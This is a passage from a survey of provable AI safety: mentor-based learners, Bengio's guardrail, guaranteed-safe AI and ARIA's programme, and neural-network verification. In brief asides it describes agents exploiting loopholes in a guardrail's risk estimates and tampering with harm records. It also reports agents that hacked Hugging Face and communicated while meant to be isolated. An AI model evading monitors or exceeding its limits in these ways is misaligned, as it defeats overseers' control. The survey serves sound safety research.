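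Take an event E that has never happened, such as a leak at a chemical plant. Let μ be the real world, and let μ_E be a hypothesis that agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w(μ_E) is the prior probability of this gloomy hypothesis, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E).

The proof works because no evidence can separate μ_E from μ until E happens. If β is high enough, μ_E therefore stays among the hypotheses that the agent considers, and the agent won't choose a plan that causes E. Its designers need a list of hypotheses rich enough to contain both μ and μ_E, and a mentor who won't cause E, but they don't have to describe E or even think of it.

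This protection has serious drawbacks. If w(μ_E) is one in a million and the designers want at most a 1% chance of causing E, β must be at least 0.99999999. The agent avoids unprecedented good events as well as bad ones. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help, but they give no limit on how long this takes. They also acknowledge that nobody could compute its decisions except with very simple sets of hypotheses.

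Plaut's group does without a list of possible worlds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume instead that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. If an agent copies what the mentor would do in situation x′ while it is actually in situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

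for some constant L. They prove that this is not enough by itself. In the worst case, an agent that asks only rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn, for instance one with a finite Littlestone dimension, there is an algorithm that works. It asks for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. As the time horizon grows, both the share of steps on which it asks and its total extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor approach zero.

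The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible changes and no resets. They describe their result as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward, and gradually stop needing help, in an environment that is "unknown, unbounded, and high-stakes". Of the theorems discussed here, it comes closest to a direct counterexample to the 2015 claim. The agent adapts, can make mistakes and starts with no knowledge of the environment's rules. But the guarantee covers long-run averages, so it permits some disasters. It also compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can satisfy it and still be careless.

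The agent may also need the mentor for a very long time. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls like

T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

Ignoring constants, the bound reaches 1% after about 100 million steps with one number and after 10⁴⁴ steps with ten. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might need much less help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

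### Starting from somewhere safe

A mentor is not always available, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) instead assumes that the agent has a safe way of doing nothing and a starting point known to be good. For example, a delivery drone can choose each day to fly its programmed route or stay on the ground. Staying on the ground earns exactly zero, while a flight earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The drone knows that flying is worthwhile in calm air, and that the expected reward from flying changes by at most L for each unit change in wind.

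An agent needs some familiar conditions to start from. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every day is far from calm, and the distance from calm grows with the time horizon T, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. They also prove that for some patterns of weather and reward, an agent that always flies on the first day, whatever the wind, has infinite expected regret.

Their algorithm stays on the ground whenever the wind exceeds ln T, where T is the number of days. It divides weaker winds into narrow bands and flies in each band until the evidence shows that flying there loses reward on average. Its expected regret is at most of the order of

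T^(2/3) (ln T)² + T × P(wind is at least ln T).

The second part is the loss from staying on the ground in strong winds. For any fixed pattern of weather, both parts grow more slowly than T.

The algorithm limits the damage from exploration but doesn't prevent it. Over a million days, ln T is about 14, so a single flight inside the trusted region may have an expected loss of around 14L, while a flight can earn at most 1. The designers have to know L and how noisy the rewards are. If conditions suddenly become dangerous at some wind speed, L may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. The theorem also assumes that the weather is independent from day to day and that a crash doesn't affect the next day's choices. If the drone measures more than wind speed, it learns much more slowly.

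### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

Hibbard suggested that where ethical properties are difficult to prove, designers could estimate and minimise the probability of failure. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that such an estimate could use. The paper considers a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high.

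Nobody knows the true risk, because nobody knows which theory of the world is true. The guardrail therefore ranks theories by their posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory has prior probability p and

α < δp.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every proposed action, at every step, is at most the highest risk that any kept theory predicts. Misleading observations can temporarily lower the true theory's posterior, but the probability that it ever falls below δp is at most δ. With α below δp, the guardrail is therefore very likely to keep the true theory throughout.

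Bengio and colleagues tested this on a machine with ten levers that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so p was about one in a thousand. To be 99% sure of the bound, α has to be below roughly 0.00001. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often.

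The limit on each action's risk also has to be very low. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is about 93%. To keep the total risk over 25 steps below 1%, each action's risk must be no more than about 0.04%.

The guardrail can also help when the agent might interfere with how people record harm. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "somebody recorded harm". With a low enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both theories. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

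Real systems would have to approximate the posterior, probably with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for its errors, and warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the network's risk estimates. They also give no limit on how much the guardrail overestimates risk.

The two buttons make it easier to compare what these methods depend on:

| Method | What happens at the first step | What it requires or costs |
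|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | The agent delegates, and the advisor's choice reveals the world | One delegation |
| Cohen and Hutter | The agent defers, because either button might earn nothing | A mentor who knows the safe button |
| Plaut and colleagues | The agent asks, because it has no earlier case to copy | A mentor who knows the safe button |
| Liaw and Plaut | The agent follows its existing policy if conditions are familiar | A policy that already presses the safe button |
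| Bengio and colleagues | The guardrail blocks both buttons | All the reward |

The agents that earn anything get the missing information from somewhere other than trial and error.

### When the truth is not on the list

The theorems of Kosoy, Cohen and Hutter, and Bengio and colleagues all assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose an action is harmless from Monday to Saturday but causes harm 7% of the time on Sundays, and all the learner's theories assign the same risk to every day. If the learner collects evidence evenly through the week, it becomes confident that the risk is about 1%. A guardrail based on the most cautious plausible theory doesn't help, because no theory assigns Sundays a higher risk. The guardrail will approve the action on a Sunday, when the true risk is seven times the estimate.

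More data doesn't correct this mistake. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory isn't among those considered and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth by a standard statistical measure. The closest theory overall can still be badly wrong about the rare cases that matter most for safety.

Cohen and Hutter avoid the problem in principle by suggesting a list of every environment a computer could simulate. But no real agent could work through such a list, and as Demski and Garrabrant pointed out, an agent inside the world needs a model small enough to fit inside it. Even a perfect reasoner fails in the two-button example, but an agent with limited memory and time may also be unable to represent the true environment, so the fallibility that Bieger and colleagues emphasised does weaken the guarantees. Plaut and colleagues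 need no list of environments, but they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped to develop, addresses this problem by allowing hypotheses to be incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that doesn't specify which one is right. The agent chooses the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best. For example, a hypothesis might be that the risk on any day is between 0 and 10%. This is true in the Sunday example, although it doesn't mention Sundays, and an agent that relied on it would plan for a risk of 10%. The designers' list therefore needs to include only a correct partial description of the world, rather than a complete one.

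*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian and ordinary Bayesian agents in a simple game with two levers, one of which can hide a trap. Ordinary Bayesian agents that started with badly wrong beliefs treated the world as mostly safe, so they repeatedly pulled the trapped lever for its high reward and often suffered a catastrophe. Choosing hypotheses at random according to their probability reduced these agents' regret only slightly. An infra-Bayesian agent is more robust in such cases, but it had substantially higher regret than the ordinary agents in a fairly safe world.

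The designers still have to decide how wide a range of daily risk the agent should consider. If they set it at 0 to 5%, it excludes the true risk on Sundays. If they set it at 0 to 100%, the agent has to treat the action as certain to cause harm and will avoid it every day.

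## Can safety be proved relative to a model of the world?

Designers often can't inspect what a learning agent assumes about its environment. They can instead write down their own assumptions as a mathematical model and let an AI act only after a checker confirms that its actions are safe according to that model. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues named this family of designs "guaranteed safe AI".

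Each design has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For each state and action, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a blackout, to an AI's policy in a given world model. The verifier calculates that number or a bound on it, and the AI may operate only if the result is acceptable. Without a world model, a verifier could check only how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs. It might confirm that the AI never orders a power station to shut down, but not that its orders never cause a blackout.

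Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
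| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside the system |
| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI writes and people audit | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
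| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Eventual full coverage, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | Search with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A sound limit with a proof short enough for people to check |

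They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The three scales are independent, and one system can use different levels for different parts, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of its users. The chess player with the move checker comes close to level 5 for its world model, because its moves are legal against every possible opponent. A grid controller can't reach that level, because in some possible worlds all the power stations fail at once and no controller could maintain the power supply.

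### One day on a small grid

Grid operators keep backup plants, called "spinning reserves", running below full capacity so that they can supply more power at once. Balancing supply and demand in Britain costs over £3 billion a year, according to *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025). An AI might do it more cheaply, but operators would need to know that its plans were safe. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on learned controllers for electricity networks, reports that the lack of safety guarantees is keeping such controllers out of industrial use.

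In Dalrymple's proposal, engineers work with AI to turn requirements, such as a minimum voltage on a power grid, into equations. The AI must prove that its actions will meet these requirements under all the conditions in the model, and a separate program checks the proof before anyone uses the system. Operators then monitor whether the real grid still matches the model.

A made-up example shows what such a proof covers. Suppose three stations, each producing 100 megawatts, together meet the forecast demand on a small grid, and an AI decides how much reserve to keep. The world model makes three assumptions:

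- In any hour, each station fails with probability at most p = 1/1,000, independently of the other stations and of earlier hours, and is working again by the next hour.
- Demand differs from the forecast by at most 40 megawatts.
- The reserve always works.

The specification is that the probability of a blackout in the next 24 hours must be at most 1 in 10,000.

The AI proposes a reserve of 140 megawatts. That is enough for one failed station and the largest possible forecast error together, so a blackout requires two stations to fail in the same hour. Three different pairs could fail, so the probability of a blackout within n hours is at most

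3p²n,

which for 24 hours is 0.000072. The plan passes. If the AI proposes 130 megawatts to save money, a single failure causes a blackout whenever demand is more than 30 megawatts above the forecast. The model doesn't say how likely such an error is, so the verifier has to assume the worst. The limit rises to about 7% and the plan fails.

The proof holds regardless of how the AI chose its plan, for any demand within the permitted range. But it covers only one day. Over a year, the same formula gives a limit of 2.6%, whereas the nuclear standards that Dalrymple cites often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year.

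The proof also depends on stations failing independently. Suppose a storm knocks out two stations together in one hour out of 10,000. The real chance of a blackout on any day is then about 0.24%, more than 30 times the proved limit, although each station may still fail less than once in 1,000 hours. Records of individual stations would not reveal the mistake, and a checker would find no error in the proof.

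### The case that nothing else will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. They want powerful chips to run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets its safety requirements. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would require proofs in the same way. An AI could write both the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. People could then rely on the result without trusting the AI, as with the proof gate for self-modifying systems. One existing checker has only 300 lines of code and can check proofs in all of mainstream mathematics.

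They expect that the finished programs will generally not be neural networks, which they think are too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and other AI tools would translate what it had learned into ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) describes a small success in which an automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that used the same method. Researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. Addition is much simpler than the skills an AGI would need, so this is only weak evidence that the translation would work for an AGI.

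Their argument that there is no other way has three steps:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his incompleteness theorem), a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them.
2. So if a system's safety has no proof, there must be some way to make the system unsafe.
3. A powerful enough AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

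The second step doesn't follow if the axioms leave something out. Suppose they describe a building without specifying whether the back door is locked. Even if the real door is locked, nobody can prove from the axioms that burglars can't get in, because they also fit a building with an unlocked door. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that computers have finitely many states, and the step holds for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, but the proof might be far too long to find.

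At a minimum, people facing a much cleverer opponent need a proof to be certain that it won't find a flaw. The opponent can fake evidence and manipulate beliefs, but it can't make a correct proof checker accept a false theorem.

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which is more moderate. It recommends a portfolio of methods that includes testing, and accepts that other routes to quantitative guarantees may exist. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also supports formal verification as part of a portfolio but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do. Tegmark would make AGI illegal unless its developers can give quantitative safety bounds, as the law already requires for medicines.

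### Can anyone model people, bodies and societies?

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that in the near term nobody will have models good enough to turn those proofs into strong guarantees about the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to show that software bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander fail. But Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, according to one analysis. With those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

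Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about its starting conditions. Researchers at Google took years to map one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Predicting whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation may be harder still, because nobody knows who will read it or what they will do with it.

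Physicists know the relevant fundamental laws very well. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physics changes. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories appear completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. In the discussion of Dickson's essay on LessWrong, Omohundro makes a similar point and adds that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Another participant objects that engineers usually derive a usable model from the fundamental laws with measurements and approximations that suit only one application. For example, someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out in practice how it freezes under pressure. The objection seems right, so a model for a safety proof will usually rest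 on observations as well as physical laws.

However, a safety proof doesn't always need an accurate prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model should allow each person a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should check all of them. In the small grid example, the proof covers every pattern of customer demand within 40 megawatts of the forecast. The same method works for uncertain starting conditions, and a model can also include many rival hypotheses, as Bengio's guardrail does. The method works less well when safety depends heavily on what people do. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer might do almost anything with it, so a verifier that checked every possible reaction would reject almost every answer.

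Designers could also prove a narrower property, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens, rather than try to predict whether any sequence is harmful. A commenter on Dickson's essay complains that it attacks a far more ambitious proposal than this one. That is only partly fair, because the 2024 paper also imagines an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies to that proposal but not to the narrower synthesiser, which gives no protection against other pathogens.

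Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate enough world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while a guarantee has to cover every harmful plan. The AI's own model might also be in a form that nobody else can audit. Their stronger general reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them.

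Operators can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. If demand on the small grid is 45 megawatts above the forecast, the model is wrong, and a monitor can switch control to a simpler backup controller that keeps more reserve. A backup is necessary because switching off a controller can be dangerous, for instance in a moving car. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving some systems only for a limited period, after which they must pass verification again or go into a safe mode.

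Monitoring helps only if there is a harmless sign of the mistake before it does damage. An error of 45 megawatts does no damage while all the stations are running, but a blackout may be the first sign that storms knock out two stations together. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated when they should have been working in isolation. A proof that assumed their isolation would not have applied.

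The machine in use may also differ from the one in the proof. Dickson points out that the owner of a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether its circuits match the approved design, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and then erases its cryptographic keys. The tamper detector would need its own physical model, which must include every kind of attack it has to detect.

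### What counts as harm?

The specification for the small grid is easy to write because everyone agrees on what a blackout is. For AI systems with broader tasks, the property people care about is often that nobody is harmed. Dalrymple and colleagues define harm by giving each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and setting a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. Roughly, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome.

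Suppose a grid controller can prevent a general blackout only by disconnecting one of two districts for an hour. A family in the disconnected district is worse off than normal and would have been better off if the controller had disconnected the other district, so the definition counts the choice as harm to that family. Disconnecting the other district would harm families there in the same way, and disconnecting neither would leave everyone without power. No controller can meet a specification that forbids all harm in this situation, so somebody has to decide how much harm to accept and who should bear it.

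*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives another possible specification, which limits the probability that the AI will injure someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. By this standard, the controller may disconnect a district, since doing nothing would have left everyone without power. But it may also do nothing and let people be injured in a blackout that it could have prevented. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their own definition as only a starting point.

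A measurable substitute can cause a different problem. If the specification requires only that the voltage never falls below a limit, an AI might meet it by cutting off customers. Dalrymple and colleagues connect such failures with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An AI that is better at finding unexpected solutions needs a more exact specification.

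Proving that a program will not harm other systems is also harder than proving that it will behave as its makers intended. One participant in the discussion with Omohundro gives the example of a program that exchanges ordinary messages with a database elsewhere on the internet and accidentally triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, a proof would have to cover every system the program might affect. Omohundro would prefer to secure the infrastructure itself, so that attacks on it fail whatever the AI intends. Engineers then need to specify only what each piece of infrastructure must never do, such as reveal a secret key. But this protects only the systems they have verified, and Omohundro acknowledges that an AI that hides and gathers resources elsewhere could be a huge problem.

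### ARIA's attempt to build it

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. Dalrymple wanted to answer sceptics who said that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a specification wouldn't be economically competitive, and that nobody would use the result.

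Dalrymple also hoped to persuade the world to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until there were adequate defences against rogue AI. He used a simplified model to argue that countries and companies could rationally agree to this if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and the restricted AI provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI during that time.

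The plan made some allowance for the modelling problem by requiring applications to be scientifically well understood, measurable in enough detail and not too sensitive to their initial conditions. The candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and weather prediction, even though weather is a standard example of sensitivity to initial conditions.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's £18 million machine-learning track. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon be available anyway, and that he would probably have selected none of the teams applying to develop them. ARIA redirected the money to tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

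ARIA then cancelled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models, and was working with companies to build and test the project's systems.

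Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that the programme will build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and, as the tools mature, verified control systems for physical equipment. She considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers "less likely" and focuses on making society more resilient.

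The reasons given for these changes don't include a failed proof or an unusable world model. ARIA dropped the machine-learning track because AI was improving quickly, and Ammann's judgement about consensus concerns politics. Cybersecurity was more urgent, and Dalrymple expected faster feedback there. But the changes removed experiments that would have provided evidence about feasibility. The machine-learning track was supposed to show, in simulation, that a learned controller with proved safety limits could outperform controllers without them. The cancelled call would have funded demonstrations on real physical systems. The sceptics' claims about cost and adoption therefore remain largely untested.

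Software also avoids much of Dickson's objection, because a program's environment consists largely of other programs and machines with known rules. Outside software, Ammann's plan suggests that the difficulty is real. For complex scientific models, such as those of epidemics, climate or the economy, people may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to find, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. This agrees with Dickson's view that AI would help more with proofs than with models.

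Safety is even harder to prove for physical systems controlled by neural networks. Ammann notes that it may not be tractable to prove directly that a network will keep a power grid stable. On the small grid, the checker could ignore how the AI worked because it had time to examine each day's plan in advance. If a controller must respond within milliseconds, there may be no time to check its actions first, and engineers would then need a proof about the network itself.

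## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed function. Its parameters are known numbers, and anyone with a copy can write down the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Researchers can therefore prove things about the function without explaining how training produced it. Further training changes the function, so earlier proofs no longer apply to the network.

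A language model with fixed parameters can still adapt, but only through its input text. A proof that covered every possible input would therefore cover everything the model could learn in use. Existing proofs cover smaller networks, and usually only a small region of possible inputs.

### Dividing a network into cases

In a common type of network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up to get a total, z. If z is positive, the neuron is on and passes on z. Otherwise it is off and passes on 0. This rule, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). If we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the rest of the calculation is linear, and standard software can quickly determine whether any input in a region leads to a forbidden output. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off.

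*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that skips most of these combinations. It starts with provisional values for all the neurons, some of which break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. The researchers tested the algorithm on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The prototype used 45 networks in place of a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network takes the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

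The algorithm proved that, in two kinds of encounter with another aircraft straight ahead, none of the 42 networks tested would ever advise "clear of conflict". It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain it. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. This property failed in 35 of 36 networks because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable and that the specification was therefore wrong.

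Katz and colleagues also proved that the question of whether some input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but that a proposed answer is easy to check. The proof turns logic puzzles that are themselves NP-hard into networks. Each puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, and each clause names three conditions of which at least one must hold. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

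y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result is 1 if any of the three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses, and some extra neurons force every input to be close to 0 or 1. Because the inputs have this small tolerance, the total may fall slightly short of n, but it can get that close only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all such networks could therefore quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

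### Calculating bounds first

Most of the best verifiers now start by calculating how large or small each neuron's value could be, and consider separate cases only where these bounds are too loose. A network with two neurons is enough to show the method. Let x be a drone's sideways distance from its route, between −1 and 1, and let the network calculate how strongly to steer back:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

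The engineers want to prove that y is never more than 1.

1. **Simple bounds.** Each neuron's value is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This is true but too weak, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons are never on together.
2. **Branching.** If x is positive or zero, h₂ is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases together prove the property.
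3. **Better bounds.** Between −1 and 1, h₁ never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and h₂ never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These add up to exactly 1, which proves the property without any branching.

If the engineers had asked for y ≤ 0.9 instead, a search would have found the counterexample x = 1. In larger networks, even the better bounds are loose, and they get looser from layer to layer. The verifier therefore alternates between bounding and branching until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

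Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bounds and branching. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108. Its makers had produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Some of the winner's results were:

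| Networks | Parameters | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice across a range of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000 to 680,000 | Plans break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the image don't change the label | 160 of 200 |
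| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them don't change the label | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label | 123 of 200 |

In 2017, Reluplex took more than four days to check one ACAS Xu property across 41 networks, and it timed out on four others. In a 2026 competition, three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of about two minutes per problem. The competition also included 100 networks built from logic puzzles of up to 100 variables, like those in the NP-completeness proof, and four tools solved them all. As with undecidability, a worst-case theorem may be a poor guide to how hard it is to check the networks that engineers want to verify.

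The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems are easier because they allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most neurons fixed on or off. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but the winner could not settle 77 of their 200 problems.

Verification often shows that a network lacks the desired property. On three traffic-sign classifiers, the winning verifier found counterexamples for 36 of 45 problems and proved none, although two of the networks were more than 95% accurate on ordinary pictures of German signs. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network for small colour photographs was 84% accurate, and a verifier could prove that 66% of its answers were correct and would stay the same if every pixel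 changed by up to 2/255. A version trained for changes of up to 8/255 was 57% accurate, and the verifier could prove that 35% of its answers were correct and stable under those larger changes.

Verifiers are also software and can be wrong. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools, including the winner (once), for incorrect answers or invalid counterexamples. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than any other. The designers of those problems had left out most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly approved everything would probably not have been caught. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while real networks run with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds.

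### Why transformers are harder

Language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to select the earlier parts of a text that are relevant at each point. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified kind in which each position draws only on the other position with the highest score. They asked whether such a transformer accepts any text at all. If "accept" means "do something forbidden", this is a basic safety question.

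The question is provably EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory needed to answer it grows exponentially with the transformer's size, n. On standard assumptions, the time grows doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

A small transformer can check a very long count. Suppose a text lists the numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on, with a marker after each. At each marker, attention can look back to the previous one and check that the number has gone up by one. It can also look back to the last place where the same number appeared, which lets it compare neighbouring rows of a table with 2ⁿ columns. These two checks are enough to verify a complete record of a machine counting up to 2^(2ⁿ). The shortest text the transformer accepts is then at least that long, although the transformer's size grows only like a fixed power of n. For n = 10, the text would have more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

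No real model could read such a text. If inputs have a limited length, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the model on it, so the worst case is closer to the one for ReLU networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues also leave open how far their results extend to the attention in real language models, which blends information from many positions. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a particular language model is impossible to verify. But they also note that existing tools still largely can't verify transformers. The competition's vision transformers, for example, had only two or three layers because the designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible.

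### Certificates from random noise

A different method, randomized smoothing, works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the original network.

Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the vote cannot change if the image moves by less than

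R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With more than two classes, *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes that the shorter formula is still valid but may give a smaller radius than necessary.

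The formula is easiest to understand when a flat boundary separates the images with one label from those with the other. If 99% of the noisy copies land on the correct side, the image must be 2.33σ from the boundary, so any shorter move leaves the vote unchanged. The 2019 paper proves that a flat boundary is the worst case, and that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the network.

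Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. As *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes, it uses a first batch of noisy copies to identify the most common answer and a second batch to set a lower limit on that answer's probability at a chosen level of confidence. This makes the certificate probabilistic, and the number of samples limits the radius. With σ at 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is about 1.23 if the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 copies, and only about 1.91 if it does so for all of 100,000.

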